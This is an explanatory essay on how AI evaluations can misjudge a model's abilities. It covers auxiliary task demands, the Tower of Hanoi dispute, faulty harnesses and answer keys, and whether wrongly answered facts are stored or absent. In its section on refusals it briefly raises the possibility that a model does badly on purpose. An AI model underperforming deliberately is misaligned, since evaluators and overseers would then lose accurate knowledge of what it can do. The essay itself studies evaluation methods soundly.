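A test can be at fault when it imposes an *auxiliary task demand*, something it requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, researchers found that people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task. Lampinen (2023) made the comparison fairer by putting a few examples in the models' prompts. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

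The fault can also lie in a limit on computation at test time. Models are known to do better when they can think before answering. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat an internal computation many times before it produces a word. It had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big. It preferred "jars" after few repetitions but the correct "glow sticks" after more.

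The third factor is interference between mechanisms inside the model. The example given is a small network trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. The network had already learned a general method, but sums it had memorised earlier kept lowering its score on new sums until further training removed the memorised ones.

An evaluator can remove a demand from the test or allow more computation, but interference from memorised answers comes from the model's weights, and rewording the test may not remove it. The resulting failures are hard to blame on the test. In practice, a model whose memorised answers override its general method is close to one that fails to retrieve a capability it has.

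### One ability, two tests

The cleanest way to detect a task demand is to test the same ability with and without it. Language models allow an unusual version of this, because their basic output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A model that has learned English verb agreement should give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". The two sentences differ in only one word, so length and vocabulary hardly affect the comparison. An evaluator can also show the model both sentences and ask which is better English. This requires the same knowledge of grammar, but the model must also understand the question, compare the sentences and report its choice as "1" or "2".

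*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares prompting with direct probability measurement on three small Flan-T5 models and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The tasks were predicting a word, choosing the more plausible of two words, and judging sentences singly or in pairs. With a few exceptions, direct measurement gave the best results. The less a prompt resembled plain word prediction, the more weakly the model's answers correlated with its own probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that failure on explicit questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammar.

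The linguist Roni Katzir held that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because extra time and resources can't help a model as they help a person. This reasonably described models that had to answer at once, but it fits poorly with models that do better after more thinking. Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities a model assigns to strings as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. That works well for grammar but seems less promising for problems that take many steps, where the probability of the answer straight after the question may not reflect what the model could work out.

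Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether auxiliary demands hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. They used 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On two tasks, completing digit patterns and solving trick questions, they compared having models produce an answer with having them choose between given answers. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so the coat costs $1.50, not the tempting $3. On two other tasks, word prediction and grammar, they compared asking models explicit questions with measuring the models' probabilities.

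For the tasks scored by accuracy, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the easier and the more demanding format as a difference in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy of p. A model with 80% on forced choice and 50% on production would have a gap of ln 4 − ln 1 ≈ 1.39. The gap shrank significantly with model size for digit patterns (p = 0.009), grammar (p = 0.046) and word prediction (p = 0.005), but not for the trick questions. In the Pythia family it stayed roughly flat in several tasks. They also tested OLMo 7B at ten stages of training on digit patterns and word prediction, and the gap shrank as training went on.

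Guessing complicates the comparison of forced choice with production. A model that knew nothing would still get half of all two-option questions right, but might produce the correct answer only 1% of the time. Its gap would be about 4.6, much larger than that of the model above, even though it had no hidden ability. The grammar and word prediction tasks avoid this problem, because guessing yields 50% in both formats of the grammar task and word prediction has no options to guess from. They are therefore better evidence that a demand can mask an ability.

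Both studies tested models that are now outdated. Hu and Frank found that the gaps shrank as models grew, so they should be smaller in today's much larger models. The probability method is also hard to repeat on closed models. OpenAI withdrew access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. For current models, task demands are more likely to matter in long tasks with tools, like the ones Qwen3.6-Plus failed in its harness but solved in conversation.

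### Counting through a scrambled alphabet

Researchers can disagree about whether a demand is auxiliary. In a letter-string analogy, *abc* becomes *abe*, and the model has to say what *mno* becomes. The answer is *mnq*, because the last letter moves forward two places. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles.

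Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave people and GPT models letter-string puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. For example, if the alphabet begins *g t b q m a r f* and *gtb* becomes *gtm*, then *qma* becomes *qmf*. The models did worse than with the normal alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. They had also checked whether the models understood the new order by asking for the letter just after or before a given one, and the models mostly answered correctly.

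Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models' trouble was with counting. A normal alphabet is so familiar that a model may not need to count along it, but it must count along a scrambled one. GPT-4 solved the puzzles at roughly human level when it could run code, and so count reliably, but did significantly worse without code.

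The two findings are compatible. Lewis and Mitchell's check covers single steps, and a model could get every one of those right and still make mistakes when it has to count two. The direct test would be to ask for the letter two places after *a*, without an analogy. The code result is good evidence that GPT-4 could work out the relation, since running code doesn't identify which relation holds. It doesn't isolate counting, though, because writing a program also makes the model set out its solution step by step. Numbering the letters in the prompt would be a narrower change. Lewis and Mitchell could still answer that someone who really grasps the relation should be able to apply it in any order, including the counting. Experiments on GPT-4 can't settle whether that ability is part of the definition of grasping the relation.

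### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) provoked a larger argument of the same kind with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models that generate long thinking, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

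The models did well with few disks, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight or more. Near that point they also began to produce less thinking, although they were well under their output limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solving procedure in the prompt, the models still failed at roughly the same size. The researchers saw the same pattern in Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces.

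This step of the ladder supplies the content, and the lack of any gain suggests that missing knowledge wasn't the problem in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues think the standard solutions were probably in the training data. The Checker Jumping result is harder to interpret because the procedure in that prompt was only to try each possible move and backtrack from dead ends, so the model still had to do the search.

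In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests for models' apparent failures on three puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the researchers scored models as failing it. In Blocks World, the researchers told models to find the shortest solution but accepted any valid one, so a model that followed the instructions was attempting a much harder problem. In the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argued, the models recognized the pattern but stopped writing because the list of moves was too long. He asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the attempts succeeded, though he ran too few for firm statistics.

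Shojaee and colleagues accepted the point about six or more pairs and dropped those cases, but observed that most of their models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Lawsen's weakest argument is the one about length. By his own figures, at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. He therefore suggests that models stop before they reach the limit. But a model that merely stopped early would leave a correct, unfinished list, and Shojaee and colleagues found the first wrong move for eight disks at around move 40 of 255.

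Small slips explain more of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and can't recover from an error. It completes the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, with a probability of 0.99³¹ ≈ 73%. It completes eight disks with a probability of 0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 8%, and ten about once in 29,000 attempts. That would look like a sudden collapse even though the model is equally reliable at every move. Shojaee and colleagues showed that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words, but a model can slip without randomness too. A constant rate of slips can't explain everything, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed by the fourth or fifth move in River Crossing.

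Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, with each request starting from the current position. Success still fell sharply at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer was at most part of the problem. However, the model still had to make hundreds of moves without an error. Having two copies of the model take turns was meant to help but made the results worse. From four disks on, the pair often made legal moves back and forth without ever finishing, so taking turns seems to have added a new difficulty.

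In River Crossing, the length of the solution was a poor measure of difficulty. Given only solvable versions, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Two pairs can always cross together and one can bring the boat back, so repeating these two steps is enough. The hardest versions had just four or five pairs and a boat for three, which allows no such easy pattern.

After this dispute, an absent capability is an unlikely explanation for failures on the Tower of Hanoi. It is still unclear whether slips over hundreds of moves come from misapplying the capability or from an auxiliary demand of the test. Shojaee and colleagues count executing logical steps among the abilities they set out to measure, while Lawsen regards it as typing.

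### Harnesses, answer keys and refusals

A fault can also lie in the harness, the software around the questions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% in one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

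Both scores are from the same day, so further training can't explain the 37-point difference. The standard harness is the fair way to compare models from different developers. But an evaluator who took 62.7% as the limit of Astra's ability would have been wrong, because arranging its context differently was enough to raise the score. The second score measures the model with those features, so anyone who uses Astra without them shouldn't expect to match it.

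Scoring can fail just as badly. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real faults in software and runs test programs on the result. OpenAI audited it in February 2026, as Epoch AI (2026) in *SWE-bench Verified* and the news site The Decoder report. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. (OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes successes suspect as well.)

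The share of failures caused by bad items grows as models improve. Suppose a benchmark has 500 problems, 80 of which nobody can pass because their tests are faulty. A model that solves half of the 420 sound problems fails 290 in total, and 28% of those failures are due to faulty tests. A model that solves 95% of the sound problems fails 101 in total, and 79% of those failures are due to faulty tests. Evaluators of a strong model should therefore check the failed items for faults before diagnosing the model.

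Evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. A scoring program that looks only for the right answer treats "I can't help with that" as an error. If a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 50, its score is 30%, but its accuracy with no refusals could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The 60% it achieved on the questions it attempted isn't a safe estimate, because it may have refused the harder ones. The evaluator can retest with harmless questions that need the same knowledge, or test a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse. A model could also do badly on purpose, which would make its score poor evidence of what it can do.

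### When is an excuse legitimate?

Blaming a model's failure on an extra demand of the task is a claim about what caused the failure, and it can be false. The claim that output length caused the failures at eight disks, for example, turned out to be largely false. If nobody checks such excuses, no test can count against a model, because a defender can always find something else that the task required, such as reading the question.

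Millière and Rathkopf count something as a genuine demand if it lowers performance, and as genuinely auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Hu and Frank illustrate the difference with arithmetic. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while turning a sum into a word problem adds reading. They admit that their notion of a task demand is informal, and it depends on what the test is for, since reading is auxiliary in a test of addition but central in a test of comprehension.

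Evaluators should therefore fix the definition before they see the results. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) recommends setting out how an ability relates to other abilities and to simple tasks before building any test of it. His example is reasoning, and he starts from a well-supported theory of human abilities in which reasoning and working memory are separate but correlated. An evaluator who adopted this theory for the Tower of Hanoi would have had to say in advance how much of the score should reflect keeping track of the disks. Freiesleben grants that abilities may be related differently in language models, so the theory is only a starting point.

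A demand that fits the definition could excuse a failure, but experiments are needed to establish whether it caused the failure. If GPT-4 failed the scrambled alphabet because of counting, it should also fail when it has to count through the alphabet with no analogy to solve. It should fail more often as the number of places to count grows, even if the relation stays equally simple. The failures should mostly disappear when something else does the counting, but not when a different demand of similar size is removed. The change must not supply the ability being tested, as the French–English dictionary does. An excuse that fails several of these tests should be dropped. For an impossible puzzle, a proof that no solution exists is enough without these tests.

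Inferring an inability from a low score also requires evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write such an inference as M ∧ A → I, meaning that measurement M supports conclusion I only together with assumptions A, each of which needs its own evidence. They discuss a competition that used 160 statistical models to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best scores ranged from 0.03 for whether someone would be laid off to 0.23 for material hardship. Before concluding that life outcomes are unpredictable, researchers would have to rule out that there was too little data, that the models were too similar, or that nobody had measured the factors that matter. Similarly, before calling a capability absent, an evaluator has to check the answer key, the harness,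 the format and the room for computation. If she hasn't, and nobody has tested the proposed excuse either, the cause of the failure is unknown.

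## Is a fact the model gets wrong missing, or stored and out of reach?

When a model gets a fact wrong and the evaluator has ruled out a fault in the test, the fact may be absent from the model's weights, or stored there but not retrieved. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares an absent fact to an empty shelf and an unretrieved one to lost keys, and tries to count the two separately. It gives the example "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The answer is Oasis. A model that gets this wrong but has the fact stored might still answer correctly if asked where Oasis played their first gig.

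### Six questions about one fact

The facts come from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. Each fact links two things in the order the article mentions them, for example Oasis and then the Boardwalk, where they played their first gig. A *direct* question gives the first and asks for the second ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), while a *reverse* question gives the second and asks for the first.

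The model answers each question eight times, and another language model marks the answers. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

The grade excludes answers that are only partly right or that don't attempt the question. For example, three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four excluded answers give a grade of 3/4. The model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5.

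Two tasks test whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model receives the article's text up to just before the answer, typically about 100 words, and continues it. In the other, it receives the same text followed by the direct question. A model *encodes* the fact if it passes at least one task. The text recreates the context in which the fact probably appeared during training. The model has to answer without thinking, so it has little opportunity to work out a fact it hasn't stored.

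Four more questions come without the passage. Two are direct and two are reverse, one of each in the article's wording and one in everyday wording. A model *knows* the fact only if it passes all four. Calderon and colleagues ask these questions both with and without thinking, and the combinations give five knowledge profiles:

- *Direct recall*: the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
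- *Recall with thinking*: the model encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- *Recall failure*: the model encodes the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking.
- *Inference without encoding*: the model doesn't encode the fact but gets it right with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts or by guessing well.
- *Encoding failure*: the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it.

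An encoding failure corresponds to an absent fact. Recall failure and recall with thinking both correspond to unretrieved knowledge, and differ in whether thinking lets the model recall the fact. No profile corresponds to misapplication, because the model only has to state a fact to answer these questions.

### Where the errors fall

The benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, and a check against web search removed any with more than one possible answer. Calderon and colleagues collected about 4.5 million answers from 13 Google and OpenAI models. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for two of the strongest models and for the largest and smallest of Google's open Gemma 3 models.

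| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they fail to recall 26–34% of all the facts despite encoding them. Thinking reduces this to 11–12%, and these recall failures account for 87% of Gemini 3 Pro's remaining errors and 75% of GPT-5's. When Gemma 3 1B gets a fact wrong, it usually hasn't encoded it.

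Bad questions probably explain few of these errors. Calderon and colleagues checked the 237 facts on which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43. They then inspected 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong, and found three mistakes.

They conclude from the Gemma 3 models that a larger model stores more facts but doesn't necessarily get better at accessing them. The share of all facts that a model encodes but can't recall directly does rise with size, from about 14% in the 1B model to 40% in the 12B and 27B models. But this share can grow simply because a larger model encodes more facts that it could fail to recall. Of the facts each model encodes, the share it recalls directly rises from 6% at 1B to 24% at 4B, 37% at 12B and 47% at 27B. So recall improved a good deal with size in this family too, though it started from a low level.

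### One pass out of two, four passes out of four

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes four out of four. This difference makes a finding of recall failure more likely. If a model passed every task with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, it would encode 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the facts and know only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of them. More than half of all facts would then count as encoded but not recalled, even though the model is as good at recalling them without the passage as with it. At a probability of 0.92, it would encode 99% of the facts and know 72%, which is very close to Gemini 3 Pro's results.

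Calderon and colleagues chose the two rules deliberately. They argue that reproducing a fact once is enough to show it is stored, whereas someone who really knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is worded. Both ideas are reasonable, but they make the difference between the two shares depend on the rules as well as the model.

How much the rules contribute depends on whether a model tends to pass or fail the tasks together. If it always passed all six or failed all six, the rules would create no gap. GPT-5's results allow a partial check. Of the facts it encodes, it passes both direct questions on 82.9% and both reverse questions on 74%. If the two directions were independent, it would pass in both on about 61% of its encoded facts, and if they overlapped as much as possible, it would do so on 74%. The actual figure is about 65%, so the two directions are not far from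 independent. An evaluator who asked only direct questions would conclude that GPT-5 can't recall 17% of its encoded facts, compared with 35% for one who required it to pass in both directions.

Chance also affects facts near the threshold. If a model gets a fact right 60% of the time on every task and gives eight answers per task, it has a 59% chance of passing each task by getting at least five right. The fact then has an 84% chance of counting as encoded and a 12% chance of counting as known. Calderon and colleagues repeated their analysis with thresholds up to 0.99, at which one wrong answer fails the task, and the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. This is good evidence that the encoding figures don't depend on facts that only just passed. The imbalance remains, though, because the stricter threshold also applies to all four knowledge questions, and recall failures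 become more common as the threshold rises.

The second encoding task already contains the direct question, so the evaluator can fix this by comparing the model's grades on that one question with and without the passage. Any difference would then be due to the passage, not to the number of tasks the model had to pass.

Some of the other results already come from comparisons that use the same criteria on both sides. In the comparison of direct and reverse questions, the model must pass two questions in each direction, and reverse questions remain harder when the analysis includes facts the model doesn't encode. The comparison of rare and popular facts also applies the same rule to both groups, although there is a complication about the size of the gaps. Calderon and colleagues keep the same four questions and pass mark when they turn thinking on.

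With thinking, the models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they didn't encode. This is what we would expect if thinking mostly helps a model reach facts it has stored, whatever the mechanism. Some of the recovered facts may have been near the threshold and passed on the second try by luck, which a second run without thinking would reveal. The 11–12% that remained out of reach slightly underestimates how often these models fail in use, because it excludes any fact the model knows either with or without thinking, and thinking makes a few answers worse.

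### Could the passage give the answer away?

The 100-word passage in the encoding task doesn't contain the answer, but it may give a model enough information to guess it. If so, passing the task doesn't show that the model had stored the fact.

Calderon and colleagues tried to screen out guessable items, and some of the examples in their screening instructions show how hard that is. One passage mentions the country singer Mark Collie's albums for MCA Nashville and ends with the statement that sixteen of his singles have charted on a list the model has to name. The instructions give this as a suitable item because only one chart, *Hot Country Songs*, fits. But a model trained on no text about Collie could get it right if it had any knowledge of country music charts. A separate check for difficulty rejects some items of this sort but accepts a passage about a stadium in Athens that hosted the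 opening ceremony of the "first modern Olympics". By contrast, one of the benchmark's own passages describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its founders, and stops before naming the bassist, Bobby Paterson, whose name would be very hard to guess.

If guessing inflates the encoding score, some facts counted as recall failures are actually absent. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, encodes only 14% of the facts, so at most about 14% can be obvious enough for any model to guess. This limit doesn't apply to GPT-5, which knows far more about charts, stadiums and other subjects that help with guessing.

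Tulving and Pearlstone's correction for guessing has an equivalent for language models. The evaluator could put an invented singer into the passage, change the details of his career, and see how often the model still answers *Hot Country Songs*. Passages about events after training ended would serve the same purpose without invented details. The evaluator could then subtract the success rate on these passages from the rate on the real ones, preferably separately for each type of answer, since charts are easier to guess than bassists' names.

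### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues conclude that language models now struggle with rarely looked-up facts mainly because they fail to recall them, though researchers have usually assumed that the models never stored them. In a comparison of facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed 20% of their Wikipedia pages, Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones.

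This account of where the errors come from seems right for Gemini 3 Pro. Of every 100 rare facts, the model fails to encode five or six, and encodes about 35 others but doesn't recall them directly. Thinking also helps more where recall is worse, adding 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

It is less clear that rarity does more harm to recall than to storage. The encoding score for popular facts is almost 100%, which leaves little room for a gap between popular and rare facts. Comparing the ratios of failure rates gives the opposite result. The model fails to encode 5.5% of rare facts and 0.5% of popular ones, an 11-fold difference, but it fails to recall 36.7% of the encoded rare facts and 15.4% of the encoded popular ones, a 2.4-fold difference. The three smallest Gemma 3 models also give reason for doubt. Their encoding scores are far from 100%, and they are the only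 three of the 13 models for which the recall gap isn't clearly larger than the encoding gap. Calderon and colleagues also acknowledge that page views are only a stand-in for how often a fact occurred in the training data.

### From the Boardwalk back to Oasis

The difficulty with reverse questions is an instance of the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A" (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023, *The Reversal Curse*). Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", so the facts could not have been in its earlier training data. They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, and wrote 30 paraphrases of each. When the question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest model gave the right description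 for a name 50% of the time and the right name for a description 96.7% of the time. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was 0.0% and 0.1%.

Given the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Hu and Levy found that probabilities can reveal knowledge of grammar that a model's answers don't show, but here they showed no such knowledge of the name. Models can do the logic, since they can reverse a fact that is in the prompt.

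Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with questions about real people. It could name a parent of 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. They were cautious about this result because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid revealing information about individuals.

The effect is much smaller on WikiProfile. GPT-5's rate falls from 82.9% on direct questions to 74% on reverse ones, and thinking shrinks the gap from nine points to two. One likely reason is that real facts appear in many documents and in both orders, whereas Berglund and colleagues controlled the order exactly. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in both directions. It also ruled out a failure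 to understand inverse relations, such as parent and child, as the explanation.

Calderon and colleagues then gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form, which tests *recognition*. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a summary of the study for general readers, defines recognition as identifying the correct fact among alternatives. *Recall* means retrieving the fact without outside cues. In multiple choice, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Blind guessing can't explain this, because a model that picks one of four options at random has less than a 3% chance of passing a question. Calderon and colleagues argue that the models must have the two-way association and be failing to recall it, since a model without it should fail reverse questions in every format.

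However, a model can also pass by working backwards from the options. If asked which of four bands played their first gig at the Boardwalk, it can recall where each band first played and pick Oasis. It doesn't need to be able to recall Oasis from the venue's name, because the options already include the band.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found strong evidence that models do something like this. They fine-tuned six open models on invented celebrities, as Berglund and colleagues had done. Each model learned some facts from sentences that put the name first and others from sentences that put the description first, then answered open and multiple-choice questions. On the name-first facts, the models could name the person from a description only 0.3–3.9% of the time, but they picked the right name out of four 65–78% of the time. Multiple choice doesn't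 simply make every question easier, because it lowered accuracy on the description-first facts. On these, the models produced the name from the description 85–94% of the time without options, but picked it out of four names only 22–31% of the time, about what guessing would give.

Lin and colleagues propose that models start from the names they see and try to recall something about each. This works for facts learned with the name first, but it fails for facts learned with the description first, which the model could have recalled by starting from the description. When the researchers asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, most of those facts began with a name. One model, trained on a sentence about the composer Uriah Hawthorne, wrote that another of the four people had composed Hawthorne's symphony and then chose that person.

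A model's failure to recognise a fact does not prove that the fact is absent. Recognition is usually easier than recall, but for the description-first facts it was much harder. An evaluator who tested those facts only by multiple choice would have concluded that the models had learned none of them.

A recall failure on a reverse question can have two causes. The model may have a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis that it fails to use, or it may have only the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk. WikiProfile can't distinguish these because both of its encoding tasks run in the direct order. Calderon and colleagues left out the reverse versions because the passage often contains the answer, frequently as the title of the page. But among the larger models, 40–50% of the facts that a model doesn't know are ones it fails only in reverse. For these facts, the evidence of storage comes from the direct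 order, where the model doesn't fail.

There is some evidence that models store the two directions of a fact separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse and found that a model learns to answer in reverse only if training explicitly makes it predict the entity that normally comes first. Measurements of the models' internal states were consistent with two separate entries rather than one fact that the model can read both ways. The models were trained in unusual ways, so the finding may not apply to GPT-5. If it does, Calderon and Yona's claim that "the reversal curse is a recall problem" is only partly right, because the weights contain the information about Oasis but may not contain a link to it from the Boardwalk.

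In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success on reversed facts from near zero to 50% by changing its fine-tuning data. This is good evidence that ordinary language models can learn to reverse at least some facts. It doesn't show whether the reversed facts were originally missing or stored and out of reach, because the altered training may have created a route that the model previously lacked.

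The difference may not matter much to someone deciding what a model could reveal. A user who suspects the answer is Oasis can ask about Oasis, and a model allowed to think may go through Manchester bands on its own. By the definition of possession used here, a model that reaches the answer this way possesses the ability to answer the reverse question, even if it has stored the fact in only one direction.

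### Outside Wikipedia

The 95–98% figure applies to Wikipedia, and Calderon and colleagues say that their results may not generalise to other sources. Wikipedia is close to a best case for storage, because developers are likely to favour it as training data and other websites repeat much of its content. Even the least viewed pages in the benchmark cover subjects that somebody thought worth an encyclopaedia article. The benchmark is narrower still, since each fact had to be a short, stable answer that a web search could confirm. The private office rules that Tian and colleagues invented are at the opposite extreme, since no model could have encoded them.

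Specialised knowledge lies somewhere between these, and probably varies a lot by field. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026), an audit of a life-science benchmark, gives a small indication of how quickly familiarity can fall. In its recall test, recognition was 73.4% for the 286 pairs in the benchmark, 37.5% for 32 real but non-clinical pairs, and 6.3% for 32 pairs absent from the records. These figures depend on the model's own report, and the two comparison groups are small. They don't show that the less familiar facts were missing from the weights, because the test didn't give the model a passage to continue. But they are a reason not to assume that 95% of the facts in a technical field are stored and retrievable with the right question.

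Specialised work also needs more than single facts. A chemist has to combine many facts, choose a procedure and notice when it is going wrong. WikiProfile doesn't test these skills, and a model could lack them even if it encoded every relevant sentence of a textbook.

No independent group seems to have repeated the WikiProfile measurements. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) builds on the finding with another behavioural test of recall failure, in which the model receives only the first token of the answer and must produce the rest. Repeating the profiles in a technical field would be feasible, since an automatic pipeline writes the questions and a full profile of one leading model costs about $500. Finding a set of documents that the model probably saw in training would be harder. If a model fails to continue a passage it never saw, the failure is only weak evidence of how well it stores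 what it reads, though the fact may still be absent.

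## What does it prove when a cue, more attempts or more reasoning produces the answer?

A model that fails a plain question may answer it correctly with a cue, on a later attempt, or after reasoning. The knowledge may have been in its weights all along, or the help may have contributed to the answer. For example, a Wikipedia passage given as a cue may nearly name the country music chart that the question asks for. The strength of the evidence that the model had the knowledge therefore depends on how often a model without it would answer correctly with the same help.

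### The first token of the answer

Suppose a model doesn't know, or can't recall, which city hosted the 1900 Olympics. An evaluator can start the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. *On the Tip of the Tongue* tested 16 open models this way, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The title refers to the state in which people can't produce a word they know, but often can once they hear its first sound. The questions came from three English collections of trivia and web searches, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. The cue gives away all of a one-token answer, so the main results cover only answers of two or more tokens.

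The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The share was between 40% and 50% in every model except three of the weakest, regardless of size. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, got 3,058 of 12,253 questions wrong. The cue corrected 46.7% of those errors and turned 4.2% of the right answers wrong, which raised accuracy from about 75% to 84%. Noise explains little of this improvement. On average, the model had already chosen the right first token in 7% of its errors. The cue changed nothing in those cases, and only 5.5% of them counted as corrected.

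The researchers also tried other openings. A random token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 22.7 points on average. A neutral phrase ("Given the question, my answer is:") made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 8B. For the two Llama 3.1 models, they also tried a plausible wrong opening, which was the token the model gave the highest probability apart from the correct one. On trivia questions, this lowered the 8B model's accuracy from 66% to 52%, while the correct token raised it to 86%.

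So it isn't enough to start the answer for the model. But these controls don't show that the model had the knowledge. An answer that begins with the wrong token can hardly be right, whatever the model knows, so wrong tokens would lower a guesser's score too. (The false rules that Tian and colleagues gave their agent had the same weakness.)

The correct first token also gives information about the answer. A model that has stored no facts about the Games could guess Paris if it is shown that the city begins with "P". The first tokens were three to four characters long on average, and longer ones helped more, as we would expect if part of the gain came from narrowing down the answer. Because a correction by the cue doesn't establish that the model had stored the fact, the researchers call the corrected errors *cue-recoverable* rather than recall failures.

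### Does the model recognise the right start?

One sign that a model has stored the right answer is that its likely first tokens include a start of that answer, even though it answers wrongly. For each question, the researchers took the most probable first tokens, which together held 95% of the model's probability, and had the model complete each of these candidates. For 43% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, the candidates included a start of the right answer, and completing them produced the right answer for 63% of those errors. For the other 57% of errors, the candidates didn't include the right start. The cue still corrected 40% of these, while completing the candidates corrected 25%. These extra corrections most need explaining, because the cue supplied a start that wasn't among the model's candidates.

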